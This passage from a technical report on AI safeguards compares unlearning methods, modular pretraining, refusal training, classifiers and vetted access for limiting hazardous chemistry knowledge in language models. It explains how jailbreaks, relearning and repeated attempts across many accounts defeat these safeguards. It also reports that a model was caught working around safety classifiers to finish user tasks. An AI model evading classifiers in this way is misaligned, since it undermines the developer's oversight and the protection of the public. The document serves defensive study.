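where $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes against the hazardous text. Because $L_F$ has no upper limit, the training can always improve this total by making the model even worse at hazardous text, and some of the weights it damages along the way also handle ordinary chemistry. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that gradient ascent tends to harm general abilities when developers apply it after pretraining. A gentler method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability as evenly as it can over every possible next token, so it aims for ignorance and no further.

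Other methods work on the model's internal representations. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, which the later layers use to make the prediction. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles those numbers when the text is hazardous. It came from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the same paper that introduced the WMDP exam. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes its objective, which in simplified form is

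$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is what that layer produced in the original model. The direction $u$ is random and fixed in advance, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the layer's output for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second term penalises any change in the layer's output on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

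Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with their filtered models, is similar. It pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward right angles with the original activations, without choosing a target in advance.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) repeats the scores that Li and colleagues reported for RMU. The changed model scored 31.2% on hazardous biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 57.1% on a broad exam of general knowledge. The general knowledge average hides some damage to subjects close to the target. The model still scored 63.2% in college biology but fell to 25.9% in virology, which doctors also study. A developer that used RMU on chemical weapons might find similar damage in toxicology or organic synthesis.

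The model still scored 45.8% on hazardous chemistry. According to reading notes titled *The WMDP Benchmark Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning*, Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit outweighed the damage to the model's general abilities. If so, the 45.8% probably comes from a model that unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, and it is weak evidence of how RMU would affect chemistry knowledge.

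*Guardrail Baselines* also reports that prompting a model to act as if it had forgotten gave a chemistry score about 10 points lower than RMU's. Because a prompt doesn't change the weights, a model can score low on an exam and still have all the knowledge it started with.

### Whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

Unlearning may remove knowledge from a model's weights, so that it can't be recovered, or only suppress it, so that it stays in the weights but the model no longer uses it in the usual circumstances. The difference hardly matters when people use the model through a chat website, but it matters a great deal if somebody steals the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score on a test of the knowledge immediately after unlearning can reflect suppression, because different prompts, probes of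 the model's internal activity or a little further training can recover the knowledge.

A relearning test tries to measure whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. Testers take the changed model and a model that never learned the subject, train both on text about it, and record how much text each needs to do as well as the original model. If the changed model needs much less, the knowledge was probably still there.

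In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 254-million-parameter models they had trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as a stand-in.

| Model | Biology text needed to match the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model changed with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |

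The original model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The filtered models needed roughly two-thirds of that amount, while the RMU model needed about a tenth, so most of the knowledge RMU had hidden was evidently still in the model.

Other tests are less favourable to unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work in which a very small amount of training, on text unrelated to the hazardous subject, restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed. The researchers concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary refusal training. An early version of the paper by Li and colleagues had earlier reported that neither adversarial attacks nor a simple probe of the model's activity could recover the unlearned knowledge. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that further training could still undo the leading methods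 within dozens of steps, and that nobody had yet compared all the main types thoroughly.

The useful figure from a relearning test is the ratio between two models in that test, since the amount of text needed shouldn't be compared across tests. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model with about a billion parameters on data without medical documents, and it caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, almost a thousand times less than Shilov's filtered models needed. This is probably partly because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages and wasn't used to the style of medical papers either, so a little practice with the style closed the gap.

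Even a model that lacks the information might relearn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model never had access to a dataset but still recovers the ability in a single training step. The example is artificial, but it rules out a general proof that removing information makes relearning slow. A developer therefore has to run the relearning test, preferably with several kinds of text and training set-ups, because a model that resists one may not resist others.

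### More durable unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to make the change harder to undo. One idea is to look for weights where the knowledge stays hidden even if someone moves them slightly. If $U(\theta)$ is a loss that is low when the model with weights $\theta$ has forgotten the subject, the training minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} U(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_R(\theta),$$

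where $\delta$ is the most harmful change of at most size $\rho$. Ordinary unlearning often leaves a model at a point where a small nudge is enough to bring the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that this approach matched the robustness of an older one that needed far more computing. It still protects only against changes that are small or similar to the ones it trained for.

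*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes adding distillation to unlearning. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with RMU or MaxEnt, then copies the suppressed model and damages the copy's weights with random noise. Finally, the developer trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process known as distillation. Because the copy learns from those outputs, it need not inherit knowledge that remains in the suppressed model but doesn't appear in them. With MaxEnt as the first step, the resulting model resisted relearning better than those produced by other robust methods, at every strength of relearning tested. Distillation takes considerably more compute than ordinary unlearning, but many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones to sell, and they could do the unlearning first with little extra compute.

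*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents K-FADE, an unlearning method designed mainly to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Full fine-tuning can undo the unlearning, but the developer can largely restore it by applying the same change to the weights again. This would suit a service where customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers. It wouldn't help after a theft, since the thief won't reapply the change.

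There is little evidence about any of this in chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that beat RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in two models, with slightly higher general scores, and its comparison leaves chemistry out. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the accuracies in biology, $B$, and cybersecurity, $C$, into one measure of forgetting:

$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2 + C^2}{2}}.$$

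A method could get an excellent score on this measure without affecting chemistry at all.

A developer that wanted to unlearn chemistry would also have to assemble its own forget set, because the texts researchers usually use, which come with WMDP, cover biology and cybersecurity. This collection of the most hazardous chemistry documents in the training data would itself be dangerous, so it belongs on the isolated system where the chemists work.

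### GRAM: a separate compartment for each subject

A developer can decide in advance where the network will store certain knowledge, instead of looking for it after it has spread through the whole network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

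Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the layer's ordinary block of neurons. The developer also labels the training text by subject. A layer's output is then

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary block, which is always on, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module for subject $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

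Training on general text updates the model's general weights as usual. Some of the time, it also switches on a random module, so that the general weights work with or without one. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. Training on this text always updates the virology module but freezes the general weights some of the time.

Anthropic's public summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen on sensitive text, but in the main experiment they learned from about half of it. Freezing them more often separates the subjects better but makes the whole model somewhat worse, because the model also learns useful things about language and science from sensitive papers.

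After training, the developer can delete a module to remove most of the specialised knowledge, and can also keep the module in a version for vetted users. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, each with a different combination of modules.

Roland and colleagues score each version by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the version predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it predicts it as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

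The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics had their own modules.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM had almost exactly the same effect as filtering, while MaxEnt's effect nearly vanished after relearning. A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict much of one, because most of the words are ordinary English, so a score of 0.77 does not by itself mean that the developer failed to remove the topic.

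The second experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The models read 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering, and general performance stayed close to normal. The relearning test gave each model about half a million tokens on the removed subject, and GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models did. Roland and colleagues say this test represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect that much more text would partly restore the knowledge.

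The researchers then removed half of the labels, in a model half that size, to simulate a classifier that misses a lot of sensitive text. The filtered model scored 0.85 on the forgotten subjects and GRAM scored 0.60, where lower is better. When a filter misses a document, the whole model can learn from it. With GRAM, the virology module has already specialised by the time the model sees unlabelled virology papers, so the module seems to absorb most of what the model learns from them.

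This could be an advantage for chemistry, where a filter is bound to miss some text. But the experiment removed labels at random, while a real classifier would probably miss some kinds of text more than others. The module may absorb a kind of text less well if it was never trained on a labelled example of that kind.

The third experiment trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only the virology module. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between the forgotten subjects and the rest grew with model size. The two largest sizes were each run only once, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings.

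The trend is measured against an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms, bigger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to have forgotten. A very large model without its chemistry module could be much worse at chemistry than its full version and still know more hazardous chemistry than a small model with nothing removed. A developer would therefore have to base its target on what the chemists consider dangerous rather than on how much the score drops.

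Nobody has published a test of GRAM on chemistry or on a frontier model. The existing experiments measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it can help with a task. It also isn't clear whether alignment training would weaken the separation. Some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, which is a particular worry for chemistry. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

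A simpler alternative did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. GRAM did better when several subjects had to be switched on together or when labels were missing.

If the developer wants only one safe model, filtering costs about the same as GRAM and is simpler. GRAM saves money when the developer needs several versions, because filtering requires a full training run for each. GRAM doesn't reduce the damage from a theft if the modules are stored with the rest of the weights, so the developer would need to store them separately. Before an open-weight release, the developer would delete the modules. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which has an obvious interest in the method, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called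 GRAM a promising way to make such releases safer.

### The earlier removable slice

GRAM builds on SGTM (selective gradient masking), the method Shilov and colleagues tested in their Wikipedia experiment. SGTM reserves a small part of the existing network for the unwanted subject instead of adding neurons. In that experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved part. For some of the other text, training switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

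The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. It retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strictly filtered model, and less of biology than a model filtered only for biology articles. Reaching the same general performance took about 5 to 6% more computing.

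In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learned from unwanted text that nobody had labelled. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the slice of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. The leakage would probably be greater for chemistry, which is much harder to separate from ordinary science than Spanish is from English.

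### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer that already has a dangerous model can't add compartments to its past training, but it may be able to return to a checkpoint from before the problem began and continue on filtered data. If a fraction $s$ of the run was complete at that point and a full run costs $C$, the new training costs about

$$(1-s)\,C.$$

If a training run takes 100 days and the dangerous ability appeared after the developer added specialist science text on day 90, going back to the day 90 checkpoint means redoing ten days of training instead of 100. This is the best case, because if the ability had grown steadily, only very early checkpoints would be free of it.

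A checkpoint can also contain nearly as much knowledge as a later one yet seem much less dangerous, because errors compound over the steps of a synthesis. Continued training on harmless chemistry might then make it reliable enough to get through all the steps. The developer should therefore choose a checkpoint by its score on individual questions as well as on whole tasks, and run a relearning test on it before paying for the rest of the training run.

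No published experiment appears to have tested this repair directly. The nearest evidence comes from Glarou and Jaggi, who combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. In their main set-up, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training.

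In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of text needed for relearning from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. Adding RMU to a filtered model after training raised it only to 0.15 million. But 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the pretraining data, so the extra training would hardly hinder an attacker with suitable text.

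They also varied when the suppression began. In a model with 521 million parameters, suppression from the start of training made relearning 13.5 times as hard as it was with filtering alone. Starting 60% of the way through made it 16 times as hard, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest harmless subject. So suppression may still work when it starts partway through a run. However, these models had read filtered data from the beginning, unlike a model that has already learned the dangerous subject. In a test with a much smaller model and no filtering, late suppression still made relearning harder, but it reduced general ability more for the same benefit.

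### Choosing a repair

No study compares all of these repairs on chemistry, so the table combines results from other subjects with some judgement.

| Repair | Cost | Time | Durability | Harm to ordinary chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | A full training run | Months for a large model | The best evidence so far, mostly from biology | Possibly large if the filter is broad |
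| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | The rest of the run | Days to months | Untested. Most promising if the ability appeared late | Limited to what the removed text would have taught |
| Unlearning by fine-tuning | Very small | Days, plus testing | Poor | Uncertain. RMU reduced virology to guessing |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Well above ordinary unlearning | Probably weeks | Better than ordinary unlearning in small tests | At least whatever the unlearning damaged |
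| Removable modules | A full run, which can serve several versions | Available only for a new model | Close to filtering in small models | Small with the module on, unknown with it off |

For a closed model with well-protected weights, unlearning is worth trying because it takes little compute and can make dangerous answers harder to get while the developer prepares a better safeguard. It shouldn't be a reason to relax security. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method designed to survive relearning, but still warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee and recommends combining it with independent audits and access controls.

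When tests clearly show that the ability came from text added late in training, the most attractive repair is to return to a checkpoint from before that text was added. Neither this nor unlearning is yet a good basis for publishing the weights, because outsiders can undo most unlearning and nobody has shown that the effect of returning to a checkpoint lasts.

None of these repairs changes the original checkpoint, and distillation and relearning tests create more copies that may give the same synthesis routes. The developer has to keep the original checkpoint and all these copies under the original restrictions until it deletes them.

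## Refusals, classifiers and access tiers after alignment training

A developer that leaves hazardous chemistry in a model's weights can still keep most people from accessing it by training the model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs, and lifting some restrictions only for vetted customers. These protections work best on a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, so every request has to pass the developer's checks.

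### What refusal training changes

Refusal training is the part of alignment training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects dangerous requests along with harmless ones that look similar, then rewards the model for declining the dangerous ones and answering the rest. It's easiest to see what this does by splitting the risk from a single request in two:

$$P(\text{dangerous help}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{answer is good enough to use} \mid \text{model answers}).$$

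Refusal training makes the model less likely to answer, while data filtering and unlearning are meant to make its answers worse. A jailbreak, an input designed to get past the safeguards, makes the model likely to answer again, and the user then gets whatever chemistry the model learned in pretraining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model answers 80% of dangerous prompts but is so awkward to question that only 5% of its answers are usable. It then gives usable answers to 4% of dangerous prompts. After alignment training, the model answers 1% of such prompts, and 40% of those answers are usable because it now follows instructions well. The rate of usable answers falls to 0.4%. But if a jailbreak gets it to answer 90% of the time, the rate is 36%, nine times that of the pretrained model. Alignment training can therefore make a model safer in ordinary use but more dangerous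 when someone gets past its refusals.

Whether a model refuses also depends on the wording of the request and the instructions around it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website improved both results. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

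Those tests cover many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often the model refuses to help with chemical weapons. The authorisation weakness is still worrying for chemistry, because the obvious way to disguise a dangerous request is to claim to be a licensed chemist.

### One request's path through a deployed system

A customer might ask for help making a toxic compound and say it's for a pesticide study. Before the main model answers, a classifier (a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or restricted) checks the request. If the classifier flags the request, the developer can block it or send it elsewhere.

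Fable sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* names Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the earlier Fable 5, lists chemistry among the subjects its classifiers flag. It also reports that the model can be set to refuse flagged requests instead of rerouting them.

Falling back to a weaker model serves honest users better than a refusal, but it protects people only if the weaker model is less dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much with biology. That may be true of long projects, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored within a few points of each other on the virology exam, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison in hazardous chemistry. A developer copying this design should have chemists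 test the fallback model too. Both models should refuse requests that are plainly about a weapon.

If the classifier lets the pesticide request through, the main model may still refuse. If the model answers, another check examines the answer, because a question that looks innocent can lead to a hazardous reply. This check should run outside the model's control. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, apparently to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

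Reviewing stored conversations can catch misuse that checks on individual questions would miss. A person might spread a project over forty questions that would each be normal in a chemistry course, and only someone who sees them together would worry. This review requires the developer to store conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default of 30 days' storage for safety monitoring of Mythos models.

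Many companies don't want an AI developer to store their research, so Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud, where automated monitoring checks them, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This is a reasonable compromise for a large drug company, which has its own reasons to catch a rogue employee. It would do much less if the company itself were misusing the model. Until the system is ready, Anthropic also lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data stored, so nobody can review their conversations later.

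When a review finds something suspicious, the developer can act against the account. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. All were in biology, although one concerned toxic peptides from venom, which is close to chemistry. In May 2026, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus spread more easily. The user had links to a military research institute. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from.

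Anthropic banned accounts and blocked networks that people were using to disguise their location. It also limited some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. Banned users know they have been caught and may try again under another name, so quietly limiting an account may sometimes work better, provided the older model is safe in the relevant subject.

These cases show that the monitoring catches some people, but not what share, since Anthropic can't count the ones it missed. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the company's claims about weapons development met some scepticism. Anthropic acknowledged that vaccine research and weapons research can use the same methods, which makes it hard to tell what any of these users intended.

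The last step is to repair the safeguards when someone finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme and has what it calls rapid-response options for dealing with them. A developer can turn a newly discovered jailbreak into training examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

### Why the account matters as much as the classifier

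Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the input check stops 90% of dangerous requests, the model refuses 95% of those that remain, and the output check stops 90% of the answers that get through. If the three fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that succeed is

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0005,$$

or one in 2,000. That sounds excellent, but someone who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%.

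The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Fifty accounts with 20 attempts each bring the chance back to 39%. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic reports that people who copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale use thousands of fake accounts. Checking identities and blocking disguised connections make each new account harder to open, and may improve safety more than another small improvement in the classifier.

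The weak assumption here is that the safeguards fail independently, as it was for the steps of a synthesis. A disguise that gets past the input classifier may well get past the model and the output check too, especially if the developer trained all three on similar examples. An attacker who finds such a disguise doesn't need 1,000 attempts and can share it with others. This is why researchers focus so much on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly any question.

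### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic published the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The constitution is a set of written rules defining allowed and disallowed content. The developer uses a language model to generate training examples from the rules, then trains classifiers on those examples to check inputs and outputs. When the threat changes, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

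Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased refusals on its ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and increased computing by 23.7%. These figures are out of date, and they don't measure how much dangerous chemistry the classifiers stop.

Anthropic's researchers released the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Its exchange classifier evaluates the model's answer in the context of the whole conversation, whereas the old output classifier evaluated the answer alone. Context matters because a list of temperatures and times can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another.

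The researchers also split the work into two stages, so that a cheap check reads everything and a more expensive one reads only what looks suspicious. The cheap check can be a linear probe. As the model writes, it produces a long list of internal numbers $h$, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them:

$$s_{\text{probe}} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high for harmful exchanges. Since the model has already computed $h$, the probe costs almost nothing to run. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The exchange classifier examines those, and the final score combines the two:

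$$s = 0.55\, s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, s_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The combination works well because the probe picks up different signals from those a classifier finds by reading the text.

The system uses about a fortieth of the computing of a single exchange classifier running on all traffic, the baseline identified in Paper Notes' *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a summary of the paper. Dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% by 40 would be meaningless, because that system isn't the baseline. Using two stages explains only part of the saving, since running the same exchange classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would cut computing about 18-fold. The rest presumably comes from using a smaller classifier in the second stage, which fits United Nations University's account that a probe and a small classifier together outperform a larger classifier alone.

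In a two-stage system, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch a dangerous one that the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The developer should therefore set the probe to flag too much, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing and the user never notices it.

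The researchers claim fewer wrongful refusals than the previous generation and strong resistance to universal jailbreaks. This is good evidence that screening now takes little enough compute to use on everything, including a developer's internal tools. But the probe needs access to the model's internal activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it, and someone who stole the weights would leave it out.

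### Two sets of safeguards on the same weights

With these tools, a developer can offer the same weights as two different models. Fable and Mythos, for example, differ only in their safeguards and in who gets access.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate honest users, but the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The broad block let people use the model for everything else in the meantime. A developer that finds its model can give detailed synthesis routes for dangerous chemicals could similarly block nearly all chemistry queries at launch and narrow the block as evidence comes in.

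Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, gathered feedback from internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research. In August it reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85%. People asking about a lab result or their biology homework benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted.

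Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, and 55% fewer blocks overall. If both biology figures described the same kinds of request, blocks would now be at

$$0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.09$$

of their launch level, a fall of 91%. They probably don't match that neatly, so this is only a rough guide.

A drop in blocked requests is an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous ones, because a broken classifier would also block fewer requests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version missed on the same test, with chemistry reported separately.

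There is less evidence about safeguards for chemistry than for cybersecurity. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations as well as automated attacks, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk. The critique calls for one partly because Anthropic's own judgement relies so heavily on subjective evidence. Anthropic believes its protections make the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, "but still not negligible".

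Mythos is for customers whose work Fable would block. Scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The programme relaxes the life sciences safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2.

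Vetting gives the developer information that a classifier can't get from text. Anyone can type a false purpose, but a laboratory, an employer and a publication record are harder to fake. The developer can also hold a named organisation responsible for what its staff do.

But verifying who someone is doesn't prove what they intend to do. The people in Leong's cases were scientists and state-backed research groups, some of whom might have passed a simple credential check. An honest organisation can also have a dishonest employee or lose a password. Vetted users therefore need at least as much monitoring as the public, and each should get only the exemptions their work requires. For example, a toxicologist who studies one family of compounds doesn't need every chemistry safeguard turned off.

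A developer can also quickly withdraw access to a hosted model. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 because of export controls, and later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic could control access this way only because nobody else held the weights.

### What wrongly blocked requests cost chemists

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable would reroute questions in areas including biological and chemical research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

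The subjects that remain restricted are central to medicinal chemistry. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that sees only the early steps of such a project has little evidence for judging its purpose. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus models for the time being.

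When a classifier sends a scientist's request to a fallback model, that model can be much less capable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5, the fallback, scores 29.0%. The test isn't specific to chemistry, but the gap suggests how much help the scientist might lose.

An average can hide how often safeguards block legitimate chemistry work. On the same test, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 a score of 75.3%, which suggests that the safeguards make little difference. That is true for people whose work rarely triggers them. But if chemists had sent 1% of the traffic and received all of the 0.38 points of extra refusals from 2025, 38% of their requests would have met one. The real distribution was surely less extreme, but a developer should measure wrongful blocks separately for working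 chemists before describing such blocks as rare.

Some chemists may not fit an access programme either. A researcher who develops pesticides or industrial coatings works with toxic compounds but isn't obviously a life scientist, and a small firm or a university in a poorer country may struggle with the application. They can use a competitor's model instead, or download an open one with no monitoring. Losing some legitimate users is worth accepting to prevent a chemical attack, but it is harder to justify when the blocked answer is in an undergraduate textbook.

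Wrongful blocks can also weaken the safeguards over time, because each complaint from a paying customer gives the developer a reason to loosen the classifier, while dangerous requests that get through usually produce no complaints. A developer can resist this pressure by having chemists review a random sample of blocked and allowed requests each month and publishing the error rates for both.

### Control before and after alignment training

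A deployed product has much more elaborate safeguards than a pretrained checkpoint, but preventing misuse is also harder because strangers can use the product.

| | Pretrained model under restriction | Aligned model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | A few named staff, and anyone who steals the weights | Potentially millions of customers, as well as staff and thieves |
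| What stands in the way | Isolated systems, short access lists, logs and weight security | Weight security, plus refusals, classifiers, vetting, monitoring and bans |
| How protection fails | Theft, a forgotten copy, or a colleague who connects the model to an internal tool | A jailbreak, a vetted user who lies, or a service running with its classifiers off |
| What evidence shows that it works | Security audits, staged break-ins and a full inventory of copies | Expert attacks, error rates on chemists' questions and records of real misuse |
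| What happens if the weights leak | The thief gets a model that is awkward to question and doesn't reliably refuse | The thief gets a model that is easy to question, with refusals that further training can remove. The other safeguards stay behind |
| Which errors the developer can undo | Excessive restrictions, and access that nobody has yet misused | Wrongful blocks, weak classifiers and unsuitable accounts, but not an answer someone has saved |

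Evidence that a product resists jailbreaks can't replace evidence that the model's weights are secure, or vice versa. A product may withstand months of jailbreak attempts while an old copy of its pretrained weights sits on a badly protected server, and a developer with excellent weight security may still have a classifier that any patient user can fool.

Alignment training also changes how the developer learns of its mistakes. People regularly try to misuse a deployed system, and the developer can use those attempts to improve its classifiers. If someone steals a pretrained checkpoint, the developer may not find out until it is used, and by then can't do anything about the copy. The developer therefore has good reason to restrict access to a pretrained model more strictly than the small number of users would suggest.

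### Do good safeguards make data repair unnecessary?

If refusals, classifiers and vetting keep dangerous chemistry away from nearly everyone, the case for paying to filter the data and retrain is different for closed and open-weight models.

For a closed model, the yearly chance of a serious attack is roughly

$$(1-e)A + pB.$$

Let $A$ be the chance of an attack if the model were public with no safeguards, $e$ the share of that risk the safeguards remove, $p$ the chance that someone steals the weights, and $B$ the chance of an attack after a theft. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both 2%, $e$ is 99% and $p$ is 1%. The risk from the safeguarded product is then $A(1-e)$, or 0.02%, and the risk from theft is $pB$, also 0.02%, for a total of 0.04%.

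Better classifiers can reduce only the product's share of the total. Raising $e$ to 99.9% brings the total down to 0.022%, and even perfect classifiers would leave 0.02%. A data repair that halved the usefulness of the model's chemistry everywhere might also bring the total to about 0.02%, but it would require a new training run and weaken the model's ordinary chemistry somewhat. If the chance of theft were 0.1%, theft would contribute only 0.002%, and good safeguards would make the repair hard to justify. If the chance were 10%, theft would contribute 0.2%, far more than better classifiers could offset. The claim therefore depends more on how well the developer protects the weights than on how good its classifiers are.

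Other arguments also favor relying on safeguards in a closed model. Anthropic retuned Fable 5's classifier within several weeks, which supports Jerry Wei's point that a developer can update this kind of safeguard. Safeguards also let vetted chemists use knowledge that Fable withholds from the public. With a broad filter, those chemists would need a separate specialist model.

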